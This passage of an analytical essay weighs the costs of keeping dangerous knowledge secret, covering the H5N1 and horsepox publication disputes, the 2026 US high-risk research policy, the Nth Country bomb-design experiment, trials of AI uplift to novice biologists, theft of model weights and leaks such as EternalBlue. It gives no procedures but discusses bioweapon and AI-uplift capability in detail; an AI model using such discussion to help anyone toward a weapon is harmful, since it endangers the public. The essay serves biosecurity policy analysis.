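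On 20 December 2011 all 23 voting members of the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), they thought the benefits to science and public health, such as help with vaccines or bird monitoring, did not justify the security risk. They still wanted people with a legitimate need to get the details. The researchers and journals accepted the recommendation, although no law required them to. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked.

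Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with responsible scientists. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international system for passing them on and that "no agency was willing to take it on". Scientists in many countries monitor bird flu, so an agency would have had to decide which of them were responsible, check foreign applicants it knew little about, and stop the details from spreading further.

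Classifying the papers would not have solved the problem. The biologist Ron Atlas pointed out that the United States can classify only American research, and Fouchier's laboratory was in Rotterdam. Classification might also have damaged cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Dutch government invoked European export-control law, so a second government had a say in who could receive Fouchier's results.

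In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They extended it to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at WHO in Geneva and called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which gave more information about how the viruses spread. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

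The board had reversed itself in just over three months. It generally thought the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared, but Berns said the failure to make redaction work had also been a factor. It is unclear how much each reason mattered. Some members may have voted for full publication because they saw no practical alternative, so the votes are weak evidence that the details were safe to publish.

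The review's confidentiality rules kept members from correcting leaks and mistaken press reports, and Ehrlich thinks this hurt the board's credibility. The review also drew attention to the two papers, so anyone interested in dangerous flu strains knew about them by the time they appeared. Lewis and colleagues regard the argument over publication as largely unresolved. Supporters still stress the needs of people who monitor wild strains, and opponents still say the researchers created a new danger.

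### The botulinum toxin of 2013

In 2013 researchers reported that bacteria from an infant with botulism produced a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in four decades, and that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They decided on their own that the toxin's genetic sequence was too dangerous to publish, and asked the journal to let them leave it out. The journal agreed "because no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the toxin, and published the test results without the sequence.

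The researchers eventually shared the bacteria with other laboratories, which found that existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, so the most alarming part of the report was wrong. They also found that the toxin was less different from known types than the first papers had claimed. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* (2018), it is a hybrid of two known types, A and F. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) reports that antitoxin against type A neutralises it but antitoxin against type F does not. The first team still had some reason for concern, because antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard toxins.

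Withholding the sequence probably delayed the discovery that antitoxin worked, but the published evidence does not show by how much. The correction appeared in 2016, about three years after the first report. To test an antitoxin, a laboratory needs the toxin or the bacteria that make it, so publishing the sequence would not have settled the question on its own. Sharing the bacteria was the decisive step, and any delay in sharing them would have held up the correction even if the sequence had been public.

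The sequence would still have helped, because it shows that part of the toxin closely resembles type A. That would have given specialists good reason to doubt the first report and ask for samples. Lewis and colleagues conclude that restricting both the toxin and its sequence severely reduced the number of groups that could work on treatments. If a second patient had fallen ill in those three years, doctors might have thought they had no treatment to give.

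The journal withheld the sequence because it believed no antitoxin worked, and outsiders needed more access to find out that this was untrue. Kantrowitz's complaint that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct applies here, although the researchers had acted responsibly by the standards of their field. In a commentary on the correction, Paul Keim, who had chaired the advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, argued that scientists who identify a dangerous result also have a duty to let others work on countering it, and that holding back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons is unethical.

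The researchers could have given the sequence and the bacteria to a few other botulism laboratories at the start. That would have exposed the mistake sooner and added little risk, because those laboratories already worked with similar toxins.

### Horsepox (2017–18)

Ryan Noyce and David Evans, virologists at the University of Alberta, assembled the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. News of the work spread in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published their full paper on 19 January 2018. The known stocks of smallpox virus are in two guarded laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States. Noyce and Evans acknowledged that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce smallpox, so guarding those stocks no longer gives complete protection.

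Noyce and Evans defended their decision in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They had told WHO about their research interests, obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. This was a lot of consultation, but the agencies read the paper at the researchers' request, and less careful or more confident researchers could have skipped that step. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for everyone.

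Noyce and Evans argued that their paper revealed little, because skilled scientists could already find what they needed in published work and unskilled people would still be unable to make such a virus. They hoped that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine and that similar techniques would help turn viruses into cancer treatments. Another argument, published in Nautilus, is that this family of viruses is worth studying because people who are no longer vaccinated against smallpox are also unprotected against monkeypox.

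Their claim that the paper added little is hard to reconcile with their claim that it shows "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". Other scientists had assembled the much smaller poliovirus in 2002, and specialists expected larger viruses to follow. But a successful demonstration is an idea hazard, which would have remained even if the paper had left out the technical details.

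Noyce and Evans thought that attempts to stop new technologies always fail and governments should control the products instead. Possessing smallpox virus is already a crime in Canada, and WHO limits how much of its genome other laboratories may hold. They admitted that most biologists have never heard of WHO's rules, and that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. Rules about products will be harder to enforce as more people become able to make those products.

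### Deciding before the experiment

The H5N1 dispute persuaded many people that journals are the wrong place to control dangerous research. Holtcamp notes that controlling the spread of a manuscript is virtually impossible once it has been written. Editors may also be unable to judge security risks. In a survey of 400 life-science journals, fewer than 8% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. Ehrlich thinks the H5N1 studies should have been flagged at the design stage, because they clearly fell within the seven kinds of experiment that an official report had singled out in 2004.

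The American government adopted this approach on 29 March 2012, while the board was holding its second H5N1 review. Its new policy required agencies to check any research they funded that involved any of 15 pathogens and toxins and could have any of seven dangerous effects. Researchers on these projects had to write a plan for reducing the risk. If the plan was not good enough, the agency could ask them to redact their papers, or it could classify the work or stop funding it. Berns said the board had recommended something like this six years earlier.

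Early review does not have to be a heavy burden. In a first screening, one group of reviewers flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports that scientists had sent to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2009. A second group flagged 1.6% of 734 laboratory registration documents and, after a closer look, decided that nobody could readily use any of that work to harm the public. Richard Ebright, who thought the H5N1 experiments should never have happened, cited these small numbers against the claim that oversight would halt science.

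Early review would have worked well in only some of these cases. The committees that reviewed the mousepox experiment knew in advance that the virus might be lethal but asked only about containment. Atlas suspects that university biosafety committees still think mainly about accidents. The botulinum toxin came from a sick child, so there was no experiment to forbid. The H5N1 studies were the best candidates for early review, because anyone who read the proposals with misuse in mind could have seen the danger.

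### The American policy of July 2026

The United States revised its rules several times after 2012. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave the May 2024 version an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024). A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, and to write a stricter policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts found its wording vague, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

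The new policy is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it to escape detection
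- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven effects it covers are nearly the same as those that led to a review under the 2012 policy, but the new policy applies to any biological agent and denies funding.

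The H5N1 experiments would very probably fall under the ban, because the American government paid for them and they made a virus more contagious. The mousepox and horsepox experiments also match items on the list, but a rule about American funding would not have stopped Australian or Canadian researchers who had other sources of money.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first item. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could threaten life of every kind. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, notes that no government had yet passed a law against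 such work and that some scientists consider a ban premature. If the danger is real, it is easiest to act now, while there are no organisms to guard and no finished results to withhold.

Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal falls, or might fall, under the ban. If it might, a new review body must examine it before an agency can fund it, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government will publish their names. The body may also check up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers declared no problem. If banned work begins by accident, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

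Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so an institution that falsely certifies compliance could face a fraud case.

The policy contains much less about communicating results. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and whether their institution reviewed the work. Journals "should consider" setting up their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" reading such papers more strictly than usual. A researcher's plan for reducing risk may include warning the publisher before submitting a paper. The definition of serious harm mentions information hazards, so reviewers can consider them before the work starts. But the policy creates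 no system for sharing sensitive details with selected scientists, a problem the government failed to solve in 2012 and would face again if an approved experiment produced an unexpectedly dangerous result.

Work done entirely on computers is also exempt, even if it designs a new biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to monitor AI use in biology rather than ban it. Researchers could therefore finish and publish a harmful design before the strictest rules applied to it.

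Private research is mostly outside the policy too. Institutions that take federal money must report dangerous work that others pay for, but the government acknowledges it needs new legislation to stop such work everywhere.

### The argument over the policy

The U.S. government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing under any safeguards. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such work. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has also written that funding agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. The health department, HHS, says taxpayers should not pay for dangerous research at home or abroad, and it has asked other countries to end such research.

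The H5N1 case supports the concern about funders judging research they paid for. The head of the institute that funded both studies was a non-voting member of the board that judged them, and Ehrlich later wrote that funders have an inherent conflict of interest in such decisions. She wanted a presidential commission with its own staff and budget. The new body is less independent than the commission she wanted, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it.

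Lipsitch was less happy with this policy than with the one from 2024. He said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary of the *Science* report by the journalists' society SEJ. The wording allows for both, since an agency could approve nearly everything by interpreting "significant negative societal consequences" narrowly, or refuse ordinary work on drug resistance by interpreting it broadly. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential vaccines and treatments, but a footnote requires officials to weigh those benefits against the possible harm, and researchers cannot easily predict the outcome.

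Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University and one of Lewis's co-authors, went further and said she thinks the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. She also pointed out that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. With penalties this severe, a cautious university may decide a borderline project is not worth the risk. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology shares that worry. He says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and better training.

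The projects that the NIH had already stopped give Gronvall's warning some support. In 2025 the agency suspended 40 projects as dangerous gain-of-function research and said they would stay suspended under the new policy. About half involved tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually expect to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses.

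## How far does written knowledge alone take someone who wants a weapon?

Hiding a document stops only attackers who have everything else they need. Suppose 1,000 groups want a weapon. If only two could get the material, hiding the instructions stops at most two groups. If 100 could get the material and had the skill to use it, hiding the instructions could stop up to 100. Secrecy therefore becomes more valuable as materials and skills become easier to get. It becomes less valuable when outsiders can work out the instructions for themselves.

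### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a nuclear bomb from published sources (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019). France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any of the unknown number that might follow.

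Livermore chose two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the records of their work that the government has released. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant explosion that a small country could build in small numbers to gain influence in foreign affairs. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track. They needed security clearances because any design of theirs would be classified from the moment they created it.

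The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966 and staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The weapon was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it. The two men learned only after their last briefing at Livermore that it would probably have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

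Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment tested only the design. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, because Livermore had picked these three from the top quarter of American PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report lists possible security leaks they noticed there and in the open literature. They thought they could not design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

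Even so, three beginners had done on paper what the wartime project needed some of the world's best physicists to do. They named two advantages over those physicists. They could read 20 years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. No government could have hidden that possibility after Hiroshima. Keeping the design secret might not have delayed a country that was already building a reactor, because a few physicists could have worked on the design while the engineers built the plant.

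When the Energy Department released the reports, it withheld the bibliography, although every source in it was public. A list of the publications that helped successful bomb designers would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the cuts, but it agrees that design information deserves special protection, even though getting fissile material is the greater obstacle.

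### Why control can rest on fissile material

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in which a bomb's chain reaction takes place. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Plutonium was the main expense of the weapon in the Nth Country report. The report estimated that a small country making enough plutonium for five to ten bombs a year would need a large reactor and plants for processing uranium and plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build at 1960s prices. Running them would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year.

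A project of this size is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a reactor under construction, and suppliers of specialised equipment may notice unusual orders. Most countries have also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements, and leave cameras and seals between visits. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Inspectors can keep track of plutonium because it does not multiply, so if some is missing from the accounts, somebody has moved it or made a mistake.

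Iraq hid a large enrichment programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991, and governments then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wider powers. Detection does not force a country to stop, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after its programme had been detected. Centrifuge plants are easier to conceal than reactors, which is one reason the Khan network did so much damage.

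Still, governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons even when the basic design is widely known, because they can watch and guard the fissile material. Design secrecy probably matters most against a group that has stolen its material. Such a group would not need years to build a reactor, but it would have fewer physicists than a government and less time to work before the police found it. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought terrorists could make a nuclear weapon if they were "really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

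### Tacit knowledge in nuclear and biological programmes

Inspectors cannot rely on counting material to guard against biological weapons, which have no equivalent of plutonium. Microbes reproduce, so a thief who takes one vial can grow more, and the owner can replace what is missing. Hospitals, universities and vaccine factories also use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need. More of the protection therefore has to come from attackers' lack of knowledge or skill.

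Research on tacit knowledge suggests that this protection is stronger than it looks, including for bombs. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed the point in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based on interviews with American weapons designers. Calculations cannot capture everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to judge how far to trust them. They learn this judgement over years, by testing weapons and having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill could be lost. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even with the old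 documents.

The Nth Country Experiment limits this argument, because its three physicists designed a weapon without such training. But the weapon was crude, and they never had to machine or assemble it. A compact, reliable warhead would have required far more judgement.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists. For example, when the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant had the written instructions and some experienced staff but still needed years to make the weapon successfully. She argues that results depend on how well an organisation shares skills as well as on who works there. Secret programmes share skills poorly because they keep specialists apart and cannot easily ask outsiders for help. Kantrowitz thought secrecy damaged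 open societies in much the same way.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks or months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that these are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms.

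Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, usually with teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. They are weaker evidence of whether somebody could learn it alone and in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is also limited. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the Soviet plant had to produce large, consistent quantities. A contagious virus would spread by itself, so an attacker might need much less of it.

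### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known attempt by a private group to develop biological weapons failed. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement with thousands of members and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, ran its biological weapons programme with his own laboratory and staff. The group tried biological weapons before its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 people.

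From 1990 the group repeatedly released what it believed to be botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from these attacks. Paul Keim, who later chaired the American advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, helped analyse bacteria that officials had collected in 1993. The bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease in healthy people.

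Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a study published in 2011. They concluded that the group had found chemical weapons easier to make than biological ones, partly because it lacked tacit knowledge. Its leaders also valued loyalty over competence and gave important work to a small inner circle. Endo could not have learned from published papers that his staff were making mistakes, and the group's secrecy kept away anyone who might have pointed them out.

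Aum's failure does not show that the next group will fail, particularly since one cause was a poor choice of strain. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for many years as a scientist at an American army laboratory. Ivins died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, one specialist carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which Aum had failed to do despite its wealth.

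### Can an AI model replace the missing teacher?

People have mostly learned laboratory skills from other people. An AI model that answers questions and comments on photographs of an experiment might be able to replace some of that teaching. By early 2025, models seemed to know enough to do this. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. But an expert had written those questions, whereas a beginner would have to work out what to ask.

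*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the only virus involved was harmless. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The participants' only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI.

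Very few people in either group finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI group also tended to get further, with more people than in the internet group reaching each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

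The trial was too small for such hard tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the central ones, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The participants had some advantages over an attacker, because they were given a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But unlike an attacker, they could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

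Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold an instrument. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave a model a picture. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the task is on a screen. In a separate trial, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, takes the contrast with Hong's trial as a sign that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared how well non-experts wrote a plan for recreating a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the odds of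 a feasible plan 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If one in ten people wrote a feasible plan without AI, about one in three would with it.

Other trials in real laboratories have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants, in which Anthropic found no evidence that its model helped, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did slightly better. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports less reassuring results from AISI's internal studies, which found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI has not published enough detail for outsiders to compare those studies with Hong's.

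### What stronger models may change

The newest models in Hong's trial came out in August 2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see what had gone wrong. In the task they examined, people first had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which needs only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

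The models had often given wrong advice about that choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the most comforting interpretation of the trial, that only practice can supply what beginners lack. It does not show how well beginners would do with a 2026 model. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful, and so probably made fewer mistakes in the lab too.

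Other evidence also suggests that the 2025 results understate what AI can do now. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that models have recently improved most on the difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risk. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In an experiment described in *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and revised them after people showed it the error messages from its first drafts. The robot then assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. A user would still need the robot and the knowledge to set it up.

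AI companies have changed their assessments accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, repeats both judgements.

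In November Anthropic tested its next model, Mythos 5.2, with teams of experts who worked on research problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were.

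Experts and people with some training may be a greater concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that someone with university-level knowledge of biology can ask more precise questions and more easily spot a wrong answer. Half the participants in Hong's trial had a background in the biological sciences, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so it could not show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

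Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not make attacks proportionally more likely. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of Hong's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought it would be about twice as likely. An attacker also has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid being caught.

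Companies are also changing what they compare their models with. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection tested whether its new Beam model helped novices plan the recreation of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a competing model, did. The trial was too small for statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun trials that include it. Comparing a model with a rival can show whether releasing it adds to the danger, but not how much both models help. If every company compares its model with the last release, the total danger can grow substantially even though each increase looks small.

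If better AI models give more people the skill to use a dangerous result, withholding that result protects against more people than before. But withholding it is less useful if a model can reconstruct it from public information.

### When the secret is the weapon

A stolen bomb design is useless without fissile material, and someone who steals a genome still needs a laboratory and a person who can work in it. Someone who steals model weights needs only computers to run them on, because the company has already done the training. The weights do not include the staff's tacit knowledge of how to train the next model, but nobody needs that knowledge to use this one.

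Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and sells the same model to everyone else as Fable 5.1, with filters that block some requests about biology. Anyone who had the stolen weights could run the model without those filters. The model could then help many people solve problems that no published paper discusses, so a theft from an AI company could weaken the skill barrier in biology as well.

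The advantage would be temporary. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that models whose weights anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a leak would provide capabilities some months before open models offered them anyway. Those months could still matter a great deal if defenders needed them to prepare.

The table compares the three cases. Its least certain entries are the numbers of capable actors. Esvelt believes that thousands of people could make a pandemic virus once researchers had identified one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think AI, cheaper DNA and automation are giving new actors abilities that only states used to have. The histories of Aum and the Soviet programme, however, suggest that far fewer people would succeed.

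| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Fissile material | Skill and information; materials are cheap and reproduce | Obtaining the file, then enough computers to run it |
| Number of capable actors | Nine states have them; some others could build them | Unknown: some states, and perhaps thousands of trained people | A few companies can train the best models; many groups could run a copy |
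| Available defence | Almost none against the explosion; control of material and deterrence | Clean air, respirators, early detection and vaccines, if people pay for them in time | Strong security before a theft; afterwards, only defences against particular uses |
| Visibility of preparation | High: large plants, inspections and satellite images | Low: the work resembles ordinary research | Training needs large data centres; copying and running a stolen model can be hard to notice |
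| Effect of a leak | Saves a programme some time, but it still needs the material | Can remove the last obstacle for a skilled person, and nobody can take it back | Gives the thief a working system at once, until open models catch up |

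## What does a failed secret cost?

A failed secret can do more harm than publishing the same knowledge would have done. Publication tells defenders about a danger at the same time as attackers, but after a theft, defenders may not learn of it until someone uses it against them. Keeping a secret also means trusting insiders, hiding accidents and guessing what rivals know.

### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA) used a program called EternalBlue to break into Microsoft Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft did not know about. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, based on interviews with former NSA employees, reports that some officials thought the flaw might be dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept using EternalBlue for more than five years. One former employee said that if a target had turned the tool on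 the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The group released one of the tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April. Fortune (2017) reported the next day that Microsoft had already patched the flaws, but many people had not installed the update. On 12 May the WannaCry attack encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which destroyed data, followed on 27 June. Both attacks used EternalBlue, as Privacy International's *Leaked NSA exploits work on all post-2000 Windows versions* notes.

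The risk-modelling firm Cyence put WannaCry's worldwide cost at up to $4 billion. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Both attacks used the same stolen American tool, and the American government later blamed them on hostile states: WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military.

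The leak caused only part of this damage. NotPetya also spread with passwords it collected from infected machines, so it could reach computers that had the fix. Most of WannaCry's victims could have installed that fix in the two months before the attack. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when the agency began exploiting it, Windows users would have had about five years to update. The Shadow Brokers also released finished tools, which even novices could use.

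It is still unclear how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. They were identical to tools that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home, but prosecutors never publicly connected him with the group.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 went to American journalists and two senators. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia later estimated that decontaminating the affected buildings cost about $320 million.

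Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI held responsible, worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He helped to analyse the spores early in the investigation. The FBI's scientific case rested on four genetic variants that researchers found in the letters. The bureau collected more than a thousand samples of the same strain from laboratories and found all four variants in only eight. All eight appeared to descend from a flask in Ivins's care. More than a hundred people could have had access to the flask or material from it, so the FBI relied on other evidence to single out Ivins, such as his unusual late nights in the laboratory before the letters were posted. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

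The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. Their committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not explored that possibility rigorously. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

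If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was one of the people the country relied on for protection. A separate panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, found that Ivins's psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Limiting access to a dangerous strain reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but it still depends on trusting everyone who has access. After the attacks the government greatly expanded biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous pathogens.

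The case is more relevant to restricted material than to secret knowledge, because an insider could still have taken spores if the laboratory had published everything it knew. Its lesson for secrecy is that vetting can fail, and that trusting more people adds risk even when each of them seems reliable.

### Sverdlovsk

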